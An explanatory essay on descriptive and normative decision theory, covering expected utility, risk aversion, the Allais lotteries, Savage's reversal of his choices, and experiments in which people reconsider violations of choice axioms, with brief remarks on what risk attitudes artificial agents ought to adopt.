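# Human risk attitudes and the decision rules of artificial agents: descriptive and normative decision theory

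## Describing choices under risk and judging them

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. In a choice under risk, the chooser knows or can estimate the probability of each outcome, as when buying a lottery ticket, insuring a house or agreeing to an operation. The usual standard of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Philosophers and economists apply this standard to people, and engineers aim for it when they design artificial agents, which are machines and programs that make decisions without continuous human input. Since the 1950s, however, researchers have found that people depart from the standard in predictable ways. Whether these departures count against expected utility theory, or give any reason to build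 machines that share them, depends first on whether the theory is meant to describe how people choose or how they ought to choose.

A descriptive theory is a theory of how people actually choose, and we judge it by how well it fits their behaviour. A normative theory is a theory of how a rational agent ought to choose, and we judge it by the reasons for and against its principles. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, add a third category, prescriptive advice, which is meant to help real, fallible people come closer to a normative standard. We judge this advice by whether people decide better with it than without it.

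One of their examples yields a claim of each kind. Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people given treatment A, 10 die during the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. Of 100 given treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment but only 26 are alive after five years. Some participants read these figures as numbers of survivors and others read them as numbers of deaths. Among those who read about survivors, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those who read about deaths. The descriptive claim is that people's choices shift with the wording. The normative claim is that choices ought not to shift when two wordings carry the same information. The prescriptive claim is that patients should see both sets of figures before they decide. This advice is less neutral than it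 sounds, because participants who saw both sets chose much like those who saw only the deaths.

Expected utility theory has served as a description of how people choose, a standard for judging their choices, and advice on how to choose, which is one reason arguments about it go wrong. Economists often use it as a first approximation to what people do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that researchers no longer generally think it an adequate description, although it keeps wide support as a normative model. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that it could also be a sound standard but a poor working method, if most people were bad at calculating expected utilities and did better with simple rules of thumb. Evidence that people calculate badly would then be a reason to change the advice but not the standard.

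### The formula and one choice

Utility is a number attached to an outcome. For the moment it is enough to think of it as a measure of how good the outcome is for the chooser. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

EU(A) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of option A, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities if the agent chooses A, and u is the agent's utility function. The rule is to choose an option for which this sum is highest.

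*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) uses a standard example of caution, in which a person chooses £100 for sure over a 50% chance of £300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays £150 on average, so someone who takes the £100 gives up £50 of average payoff to avoid the chance of getting nothing. A person's risk attitude is how much average payoff she will give up to narrow or widen the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-neutral person gives up none and considers only the average.

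Taking the sure £100 is consistent with expected utility theory. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root. The sure £100 then has an expected utility of √100 = 10, while the gamble has 0.5 × √300 + 0.5 × √0, or about 8.66, so the sure sum is better. With this utility function, the gamble is worth as much as a certain £75. If utility is instead linear in money, the two figures are 100 and 150, and the gamble is better. The theory recommends the sure £100 when the first £100 adds more utility than the next £200 would.

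A curve like the square root has decreasing marginal utility, which means that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money works this way. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, a ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and paying 9,000 ducats for it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. The square-root curve gives the same kind of result when applied to a person's total wealth. Someone who owns nothing should take the sure £100, as before. Someone who already owns £10,000 should gamble, because the gamble gives her an average utility of about 100.74, while the sure sum gives her √10,100, or about 100.50.

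### Two readings of utility

The square root did all the work in that example, and decision theorists disagree about what such a curve is a curve of.

On the substantive reading, utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, or how far it advances her goals. If her curve bends, a second £100 does less for her than the first, and this would be true even if nobody ever offered her a gamble. On the formal reading, utility only represents consistent preferences. Mathematicians have proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, some utility function exists for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Her "utility" is any function that fits her preferences in this way. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't alter any choice, but squaring it would turn the square-root curve into a straight line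 and reverse the choice between the £100 and the gamble.

The two readings differ over a person who values every pound equally and still takes the sure £100. She might be collecting for a charity where each pound buys one more meal, and think that every meal matters equally. Falling value cannot explain her caution. This is pure risk aversion, which is aversion to risk in the thing valued, beyond what the falling value of extra units explains.

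On the substantive reading, expected utility theory rules out her choice of the sure £100. Her utilities must equal the values she places on the outcomes, which are 100 for the sure sum and 300 or 0 for the gamble. The expected utilities are therefore 100 for the sure sum and 150 for the gamble. A different utility curve can't make her choice fit the theory, because her values already fix the curve. The formula only multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, so it can't include a separate dislike of spread.

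The formal reading does not assume that utility equals value, so the square-root curve can be used again to describe her choice. If it also fits her other choices, she counts as maximising expected utility and there is nothing to criticise. The bend in the curve may now reflect her caution, the falling value of additional money, or both, and we cannot tell which from her preferences among gambles.

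This tolerance is limited because all her preferences must fit a single curve, and some common patterns of choice fit none. The best known are the Allais preferences, which go back to a pair of choices between lotteries from the early 1950s. On the substantive reading, a person could follow the rule "maximise expected utility" by consulting her desires and beliefs. On the formal reading, as Thoma observes, the rule is odd advice. If a person's preferences meet the conditions, she need only act on them, and if they don't, she has no utility function to maximise. The formal reading therefore reduces the rule to a requirement of coherent preferences. The difference matters for artificial agents because, according to Thoma, their designers widely presuppose the substantive reading, which makes risk neutrality about the agent's goals their default.

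### Independence and the case for the rule

Independence, the most disputed of the conditions, is the principle that a part shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Thoma illustrates it with a game for beer. Suppose you would rather play for a 10% chance of a pitcher than for a 20% chance of a pint. You then learn that the game may not take place tonight. If the chance of cancellation is the same whichever prize you choose, it gives you no reason to switch. The statistician Leonard Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two acts should not depend on states of the world in which both have the same result.

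In the expected utility formula, a part that two options share adds the same amount to both sums, so it cancels when the options are compared. Anyone who thinks a shared part can matter to the choice therefore disagrees with the formula itself, on either reading of utility.

Some apparent violations of the independence axiom arise because outcomes are described in too little detail. In Machina's paradox, two lotteries each give a 99% chance of a trip to Venice. In the remaining 1%, the first leaves you bored at home and the second gives you a film about Venice. Many people would normally choose the film over boredom, but here they prefer the first lottery because the film would remind them of the trip they had just missed. The trip affects their ranking even though both lotteries offer the same chance of it. The violation disappears if watching the film in disappointment counts as a different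 outcome from merely watching it. That redescription seems right in this case, but a theorist who can divide outcomes as finely as she likes can reconcile almost any pattern of choice with the axiom. Claiming that people violate independence therefore requires a judgement about which differences between outcomes it is reasonable to care about.

Two standard arguments support expected utility as a normative theory, and neither starts from evidence about how people actually choose. The first is a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms, including independence and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The second is that maximising expected utility gives good results as a policy over many choices.

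### From what people choose to what one ought to choose

Suppose a survey found that nine people in ten behave like the charity collector. This would show how people choose, but not that one ought to choose that way, or even that one may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that utility theory's false predictions about people do not settle whether people should follow it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* applies the point to machines in its section *Prospect Theory*. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's descriptive model, predicts human decisions better than utility theory does, but the textbook says that a better match to human choices does not make a theory the best one for an artificial agent.

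Hardly anyone would want to eliminate the gap between descriptive and normative theory. For example, people in experiments sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one should not turn down an option that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome. For Bell and colleagues, a descriptive theory should explain such violations and an adviser should try to reduce them, but a normative theory that permitted them would be unsatisfactory for that reason. If some common choices are plainly mistakes, a choice is not rational just because many people make it.

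An observation of how people choose might still matter to a rule in four ways, each of which needs a further premise.

People's choices might be evidence about what is rational. The economist Maurice Allais held that where general principles leave a question open, one can look at the conduct of people whom one has other grounds to consider rational. This assumes that those people are reliable on the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible defence in Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that the majority of a large group of independent voters can be very reliable even if each voter is only modestly so. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem fits this case poorly, though. A choice that violates the independence principle can perhaps count as a vote against it, but someone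 whose choice conforms to the principle may never have considered it, so her choice is not a vote in its favour. A widely shared illusion would also make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority of a larger group would then be more likely to be wrong. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went much further than Allais and argued that behavioural evidence cannot, even in principle, show people to be irrational, because theories of good reasoning are tested against the same ordinary judgements as descriptive theories. That is hard to accept when people violate stochastic dominance.

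A more cautious approach is to discount first reactions and test whether people accept an axiom on reflection, by observing what they prefer after seeing that their choices conflict with it. This assumes that considered agreement has an authority that a first reaction lacks. The assumption is plausible, but reflection does not always give a clear answer. When the participants in the cancer study saw that their answers were inconsistent, most were inclined to change one but were unsure which. An adviser can also steer the reflection. Bell and colleagues describe leading a client through a chain of easy comparisons until he concludes that he preferred A to C all along, and they think it is worth trying to build a chain to the opposite conclusion.

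Choices can also be used to measure what people want. Any procedure for measuring a person's risk attitude, whether a set of lotteries or a questionnaire, is an elicitation. This use of choices takes the expected utility rule as given and infers one of its inputs, the utility function. If a man takes the sure £100, one infers that the first £100 is worth more to him than the next £200. The inference depends on a premise about how his choices relate to his values, usually that he is maximising expected utility in the substantive sense. In the charity collector's case, that premise leads to the false conclusion that later meals matter less to her. The method also assumes that people already have complete utility functions. Bell and colleagues doubt this, and think that an analyst and a client have to construct one bit by bit.

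Finally, a risk attitude can be an instruction from the person the agent serves. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* advises anyone building a medical diagnostic system to find out which risks the patients are prepared to take. Thoma argues that an artificial agent acting for an individual user should follow that user's considered attitude to risk as well as her ranking of outcomes. This argument rests on a moral premise about who has the authority to decide. A patient who wants the safer treatment does not have to prove that rationality requires caution, as long as a reasonable person could hold her attitude and the decision is hers to make. But the attitude must be one she actually holds. If she picks a treatment only because the leaflet counted deaths instead of survivors, her choice is weak evidence of her attitude to risk.

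## The Allais lotteries and Savage's reversal

Maurice Allais devised his challenge to the independence axiom in 1952. It uses four lotteries, with these chances of each prize:

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

When people choose between A and B and then, separately, between C and D, many choose A and D. These choices are called the Allais preferences. Savage (1972) explains the appeal of both choices in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A guarantees a large fortune, and the chance of a very large one does not seem to make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. C and D offer nearly the same chance of winning, so D looks better because its prize is much larger.

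On average, B pays $390,000 more than A, and D pays $390,000 more than C. Someone with the Allais preferences gives up that sum for safety by choosing A over B but not when choosing D over C, and no utility curve can explain both choices.

### Why no utilities fit both choices

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

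u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1).

The two results contradict each other. The proof puts no restriction on the three utilities, so the contradiction holds however quickly the value of extra money falls and however bad it would be to end up with nothing.

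The subtractions correspond to the independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, while C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Without the shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of a further lottery, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that this restatement needs another principle, that a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. The Allais preferences conflict with expected utility theory, but they could violate this principle instead of independence. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly because alternative theories are mathematically easier to build if they keep the two-stage principle.

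*Risk and Rationality* (Briggs, 2015), a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book of the same name, gives three possible responses to people who prefer A and D. One can reject expected utility theory, as Buchak does, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. A person who wins nothing with B has passed up a certain million, so she may feel regret that someone who wins nothing with D does not. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 10 and 11.5. D then beats C by 1.15 to 1.10, and B beats A by 10.05 to 10. If regret lowers the utility of winning nothing with B by more than 5, A beats B and the contradiction disappears. But with these numbers, the regret has to outweigh half the utility of a million dollars. The redescription also doesn't help a person who chooses A and D without expecting such regret, as some might.

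### Paris, May 1952

From 12 to 17 May 1952, the French national research centre, the CNRS, held a conference in Paris on risk in economics. Most of the American participants, including Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, defended expected utility theory. Their main opponents were the Frenchmen Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Savage had come to present an early version of his axioms. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Allais asked him to make the two choices during a lunch break, and Savage chose A and D, violating one of his own axioms.

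The printed proceedings do not mention the exchange or the lotteries, which Allais published in 1953. They do contain a grimmer example from Morlat, which Mongin reprints:

| Option | Guillotined | Win 1,000 francs | Win 2,000 francs | Win 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| First pair, riskier | 2% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
| Second pair, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0% |
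| Second pair, riskier | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Morlat reported that many people he thought reasonable took the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, where the risks of death seem very similar. This pattern also violates expected utility theory. None of the four options is free of risk, so the attraction of a guaranteed prize cannot fully explain such choices.

Most surveys of decision theory now present the Allais lotteries as evidence that expected utility theory misdescribes people. Mongin argues from the proceedings that the dispute in Paris was instead about the theory's normative standing. Samuelson said he no longer claimed that the theory was empirically valid and would defend it as a normative theory. Only Milton Friedman argued at length that it describes how people behave. Allais replied that the one real problem was whether a rational man should follow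 the theory. Some historians, including Francesco Guala, have held that the theory's defenders retreated to a normative reading after encountering Allais's counterexamples. The proceedings are evidence against this, since Samuelson and Jacob Marschak were already defending the theory on normative grounds at the conference.

### The table of tickets

Savage did not conclude from his lunchtime answers that the axiom was wrong. In his book he imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets that would produce the same four lotteries. He used prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, but the reasoning is the same with the sums above:

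| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Both choices then depend on whether he would exchange a certain million for ten chances in eleven of winning five million. He would keep the million, so he concluded that he preferred A to B and, contrary to his first reaction, C to D.

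The table shows that the two answers must match, but not which one to change. Someone who prefers the ten chances in eleven should keep D and switch from A to B. Savage decided which answer to change by consulting what he called his purely personal taste.

Savage wrote of reversing his preference between C and D, "I have corrected an error." Because preferences are subjective, he had to explain how one could be an error. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling beside such a large sum. Then the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. He was inclined to buy the radio because he compared its price with the car's, and he rejects that inclination once he considers the radio as a separate purchase.

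Savage allowed judgements about cases to count against a normative theory, including his own, if they survived reflection. He thought that someone who deliberated thoroughly and still had preferences that conflicted with the sure-thing principle would have to abandon or modify it. He compared such a person to Daniel Bernoulli, who gave up average payoff as a standard because it had unacceptable implications in particular cases. Savage revised his own conflicting preferences on reflection, although he still found his first answers attractive. Experiments can test whether other people revise theirs as he did.

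Dietrich and colleagues break Savage's reasoning into steps. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he prefers C to D. Assuming that any other ticket comes up, he is indifferent. He does not regard the first possibility as virtually impossible, so he prefers C to D overall. He never uses the premise "rationality requires me to obey the axiom". He reasons from attitudes he already has, by a rule that seems right to him, and arrives at a preference that satisfies the axiom. They conclude that a person can come to satisfy the theory by reasoning.

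They deny, however, that this entitles an economist to treat other people's violations as errors and correct them through policy. A violation shows only that a person's preferences are inconsistent. To correct the inconsistency by that person's own standards, the economist would also have to know which preference came from faulty thinking, a judgment Savage made himself about his own preferences.

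### Objections to the table

The economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had chosen a convenient arrangement of the tickets. Suppose D's $5 million prizes go to tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. D still offers a 10% chance of $5 million, but C and D no longer differ on the same tickets as A and B, so the two choices no longer reduce to one. Mongin accepts the objection and calls Savage's reasoning specious.

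That seems too harsh. The objection shows that Savage also needs the premise that it doesn't matter which tickets win, as long as the chances of each prize stay the same. Allais could hardly reject this premise, because he accepted stochastic dominance. Two versions of D with identical chances each do at least as well as the other at every level of prize, so they must be equally good. By transitivity, anyone who prefers C to one version should then prefer it to the other. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*, a 1987 abstract from Bell Labs, suggests moving the debate from independence to these two principles, transitivity and the rule that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. A critic could escape Savage's argument by giving up either principle, but Allais wanted to keep both.

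Allais's better objection concerns tickets 12 to 100. He held that one cannot value the chances in a lottery in isolation, because they can complement each other. Eleven chances of winning a million make the prize certain in A, where the other 89 tickets also pay a million, but leave it unlikely in C, where the other 89 pay nothing. Samuelson had argued at the conference that a part shared by both lotteries cannot matter, since if it comes up the result is the same whichever one chose. Allais answered that Samuelson was reasoning from a point after some of the uncertainty had been resolved, whereas the person has to choose while all the chances are still open.

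A defender of Savage can reply that only one ticket comes up, and a person who holds ticket 1 gets no benefit from what ticket 50 would have paid. This is a serious argument but not a proof, because Allais claims that a guarantee is worth something at the time of choosing. The table does not settle the matter either. Looking only at tickets 1 to 11 applies the sure-thing principle, as Savage acknowledged, so someone who doubts the principle has no reason to do it. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes a view on which any expected utility analysis is merely an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. On this view, Savage found a good reason to revise his own choice but did not show that everyone must revise theirs.

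### Allais's evidence from rational people

In a second objection, Allais treated the choices of rational people as evidence about rationality. Mongin reconstructs this argument in four steps.

1. Expected utility theory does not describe real people, and both sides agree on this.
2. The open question is whether it describes a rational person. Deriving the theory from axioms does not answer this, because one can ask the same question about the axioms.
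3. An abstract definition of rationality is too weak to yield the theory. Allais thought that a rational person has consistent ends and uses appropriate means to them. For choices under risk this requires an ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and respect for stochastic dominance. The Allais preferences satisfy all of these.
4. Where the abstract definition is silent, one can observe how rational people in fact choose. Some of them choose A and D.

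The appeal to observation therefore depends on step 3. Allais considered and rejected one candidate for a stronger general principle, Marschak's argument that maximising expected utility succeeds in the long run. If that argument or another defence of independence works, observed choices are not needed to decide whether rationality requires independence.

The weak form of the conclusion is that a rational person may depart from expected utility theory, and the strong form is that rationality sometimes requires it. The weak form would have been enough to refute Samuelson, who claimed that the axioms follow from the idea of rationality under risk. The strong form is much harder to establish, because it requires A and D to be the only choices that fit the principles a rational person lives by. Allais was clearly tempted by the strong form, but showing that some sensible people choose A and D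 doesn't support the claim that people who choose A and C are irrational.

In 1952 Allais also sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. He did not publish the results, from 101 respondents, until 1979. On the lotteries, 46% violated expected utility theory. The questionnaire was mainly meant to estimate people's utility functions, and he gave the counterexamples only about a dozen lines. Still, the 46% figure fits poorly with the strong conclusion, because Allais had picked these respondents as likely to be rational and slightly more than half of them chose as the theory allows.

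### Who counts as rational?

Allais approached mostly decision theorists, along with students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. Critics have mocked this choice, and Mongin thinks they have some reason to, since neither a reputation as a theorist nor success in examinations guarantees rationality.

The argument also risks circularity. The results will support independence if only people who obey it count as rational, and Allais if people who break it for good reasons count too. Allais saw this and required that people be judged rational without reference to their choices involving chance. That removes the circularity, but the argument then assumes that people who are rational in other matters are also right about lotteries. An engineer, however, may be excellent at calculating probabilities and still be swayed by the word "certain". One can't test the assumption by comparing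 people's choices under risk with the correct ones, because the two sides disagree about which choices are correct.

Savage's case shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. He was as well qualified as anyone, yet he chose D at lunch, which supports Allais, and C on reflection, which supports his own theory. Mongin suggests that Allais's rational man chooses after full reflection, follows general rules he is prepared to defend, and does not later change his mind. By that test, Savage's lunchtime answer is not evidence for Allais.

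Mongin proposes selecting the rational subjects during the experiment. Subjects would first choose between lotteries, then say which general rules they endorse, and then face a new set of choices. Those whose final choices follow the rules they endorsed would count as rational, even if they had to abandon their first choices. This avoids both circularity and the appeal to reputation, because a subject can pass by endorsing independence or a rule such as "prefer certainty when the certain prize is large". But passing shows only that her choices and rules agree. Someone who endorsed the rule "take whichever option comes first on the page", and stuck to it, would also pass. The procedure can identify people who mean what they choose, but we still need a further reason to think their rules are good.

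### The same dispute about reasoning

Philosophers have written rather little about how Allais's lotteries bear on rationality, but they have argued at length over a similar question about inference. Nelson Goodman held that defining the difference between valid and invalid inductive inferences is like defining any word with an established use. In his view, rules of reasoning are justified by how well they fit the inferences people make and approve of. We give up a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Savage did something similar when his choice between C and D conflicted with his axiom and he kept the axiom.

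Goodman's brief discussion leaves it unclear whose inferences count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "we" could mean experts or everybody, and the relevant judgements could be first reactions or considered ones. It is also unclear whether other considerations count, such as whether a method leads to the truth in the long run. L. Jonathan Cohen's claim that experiments cannot show people to be irrational depends on counting only the immediate, untutored judgements of ordinary people. A normative theory built only from those judgements cannot imply that people are systematically irrational, though it can allow for slips. In the case of the lotteries, Cohen's approach would give Savage's answer at lunch more authority than the one he reached with his table, which is hard to defend unless reflection usually makes judgement worse.

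Two philosophers challenged this line of thought. Stephen Stich, in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), objected that people can bring bad rules and bad judgements into agreement. Many accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, even when it is stated as a general rule. Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), denied that theories of good reasoning must draw on the same evidence as theories of how people reason. A theory of good reasoning can also draw on wider philosophical and scientific theories, so a common habit of thought may count as bad reasoning on such a theory.

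Stich's objection also counts against treating Mongin's consistent subjects as authorities, since the gambler's rules and bets may be perfectly consistent with each other. Stein's objection lets a defender of independence overrule popular choices, but only if she has an argument for the axiom that does not rest on its popularity.

### Can agreement count as evidence?

Condorcet's jury theorem does not easily support Allais's argument. It would let many moderately reliable choosers stand in for a few certified rational ones, but it is hard to decide what they are voting on. If every choice that fits expected utility theory counted as a vote for independence, independence would have won 54% to 46% in Allais's own survey. In five early experimental studies that Mongin reviews, violations ranged from 27% to 61%, so the majority would favor independence in some studies and oppose it in others.

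But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choices that merely conform to the axiom are not evidence for it. Choices can then count only against the axiom, so we learn nothing by counting how many fall on each side. One could instead ask people whether it is irrational to choose A and D, a yes-or-no question whose answer need not match a person's own choices. But the evidence would then be opinions about rationality rather than the choices that Allais wanted to use.

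The theorem requires voters to be both reliable and independent. Even with a proper ballot, choosing experts, as Allais did, may make each voter more reliable but would make them less independent, because people who attended the same seminar or read the same books are likely to make the same mistakes. Ordinary people have less training in common, but they may share an illusion, such as one that makes them overvalue certainty.

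### Norms that shape descriptions

When the Allais lotteries and similar results led theorists to build new descriptive models, the theorists gave up independence but nearly always kept transitivity and stochastic dominance. Guala and the economist Chris Starmer think a prior view of what is rational guided this selection, which would mean that norms influenced descriptive theory. If so, the models are not independent evidence that people obey transitivity and dominance, or that these principles survived a test that independence failed, because the theorists assumed both principles from the start.

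Starmer finds a possible justification for the practice in a 1952 paper by Friedman and Savage, and disputes it. The argument is that most people would recognize a genuine principle of rationality and act on it, so a descriptive theory can safely assume that they do. But Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was as readily accepted as the sure-thing principle, and he violated it himself over lunch. If people can find a principle evident and still not act on it, theorists cannot assume that people obey dominance or transitivity. Otherwise, the frequent violations of independence show that independence was never a genuine principle, which Savage denied.

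## Experiments that let people reconsider their choices

Experimenters can put other people in Savage's position by showing them that their choices break an axiom and letting them reconsider. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) use this test, which the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010, in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. People who change their choice regard it as a mistake, so expected utility theory remains a standard they accept. If they keep it, they regard it as reasonable, and the theory may be the wrong standard.

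People's answers in these experiments are hard to interpret. Someone who keeps a choice that violates an axiom may reject the axiom, but she may also have missed the conflict or grown tired of the questions. If she changes her choice, she may have seen a mistake or may want to please the experimenter.

### Discussion, argument and practice

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran an early experiment of this kind with business executives in 1968. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes how he gave them choices designed to make them violate several principles, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. This experiment and a 1979 follow-up suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But the executives could probably guess which answers MacCrimmon preferred. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026)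 also criticises the early studies for using small samples and offering little or no financial incentive.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 participants written arguments against the choices they had just made. Seventeen of them had the Allais preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Participants who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for violating it. Few changed their choices. Arguing both ways matters because an experiment that argues only for an axiom gives its supporters no reason to abandon it. The study was small and its choices were hypothetical, but Herweg and colleagues report that experiments published in 2024 and 2025 confirmed the result by modern standards.

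Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) instead let people learn from experience. They had people make repeated lottery choices, and violations became less common when participants saw the outcomes. Herweg and colleagues place this among several studies in which people reconsidered their choices without being taught the axioms, and say that this tends to bring choices closer to expected utility theory. But this is weak evidence that people accept the axiom, because someone who has watched many lotteries pay out may start to think about averages, which are a good guide over a long series, and worry less about a single loss. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that if people never see the rule, an experimenter can't tell whether they favour the original choice or the revised one.

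They also describe a survey about retirement savings that came closer to Savage's experience. Respondents made the same decisions under different descriptions, and the researchers then explained where each person's answers conflicted, without stating any axiom. Herweg and colleagues report that respondents who saw a simple lottery and its multi-stage equivalent together revised their choices, on average, towards what independence requires.

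### Choosing the axiom first

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict between those axioms and their choices. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to one randomly selected decision.

Participants first looked at rules drawn with coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries. Six of the rules were axioms, six were their opposites and six were meaningless. Participants could let each rule make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. Someone who selected transitivity, and who preferred A to B and B to C, would automatically receive A rather than C if that question determined her payment. The opposite rule would give her C.

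Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies that had found violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. People who selected an axiom were no more likely to obey it than people who did not. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The table covers cases in which people broke an axiom they had selected.

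| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Whatever one picks from three options, one also picks from two of them | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Whoever picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | One makes the same choice whenever the same pair comes up | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
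| Branch independence | Replacing a shared part with another shared part does not alter the choice | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third lottery does not alter the choice | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | One picks the option with the better chance of reaching every level of prize | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the axiom, or changed their choices and dropped the axiom as well.

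Across all 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In a draft also called *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. The published paper claims only that violations can be mistakes, which fits the figures better.

Correction rates varied widely across axioms. People corrected between 66% and 79% of violations of the first three axioms in the table, but only about a third of violations of independence and dominance. The experiment used mixtures of lotteries to present independence, dominance and branch independence, but not the other axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they can't tell whether people care less about these three axioms or find it harder to see why their choices break them.

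The dominance results suggest that difficulty is at least part of the explanation. Dominance was the most popular axiom, yet people left about half of their violations of it uncorrected. Keeping a choice therefore doesn't show that someone has considered the axiom and rejected it. Fatigue probably contributes too. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

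Branch independence is the closest match to the Allais lotteries, whose two pairs differ only in the shared part. People corrected about 12 of the 22 violations, and nobody simply dropped the axiom. This is only weak evidence for Savage, because the experiment tested branch independence with a single question.

### Pressure to agree

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules to check whether participants selected the axioms because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. People who agreed with whatever they saw would have selected the opposites too. The final stage also used neutral wording and let people resolve a conflict between a rule and their choices by changing either one. When people resolved a conflict, they changed their choices in 79% of cases involving an axiom but only 36% of cases involving an opposite rule.

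The opposites rule out blind agreement, but they are so implausible that a participant could reject them and still select a sensible-looking axiom to please the experimenter. Critics cited by Herweg and colleagues also argue that absurd rules make the axioms beside them look better. The coloured circles don't show why someone might want to break an axiom, for instance to avoid regret.

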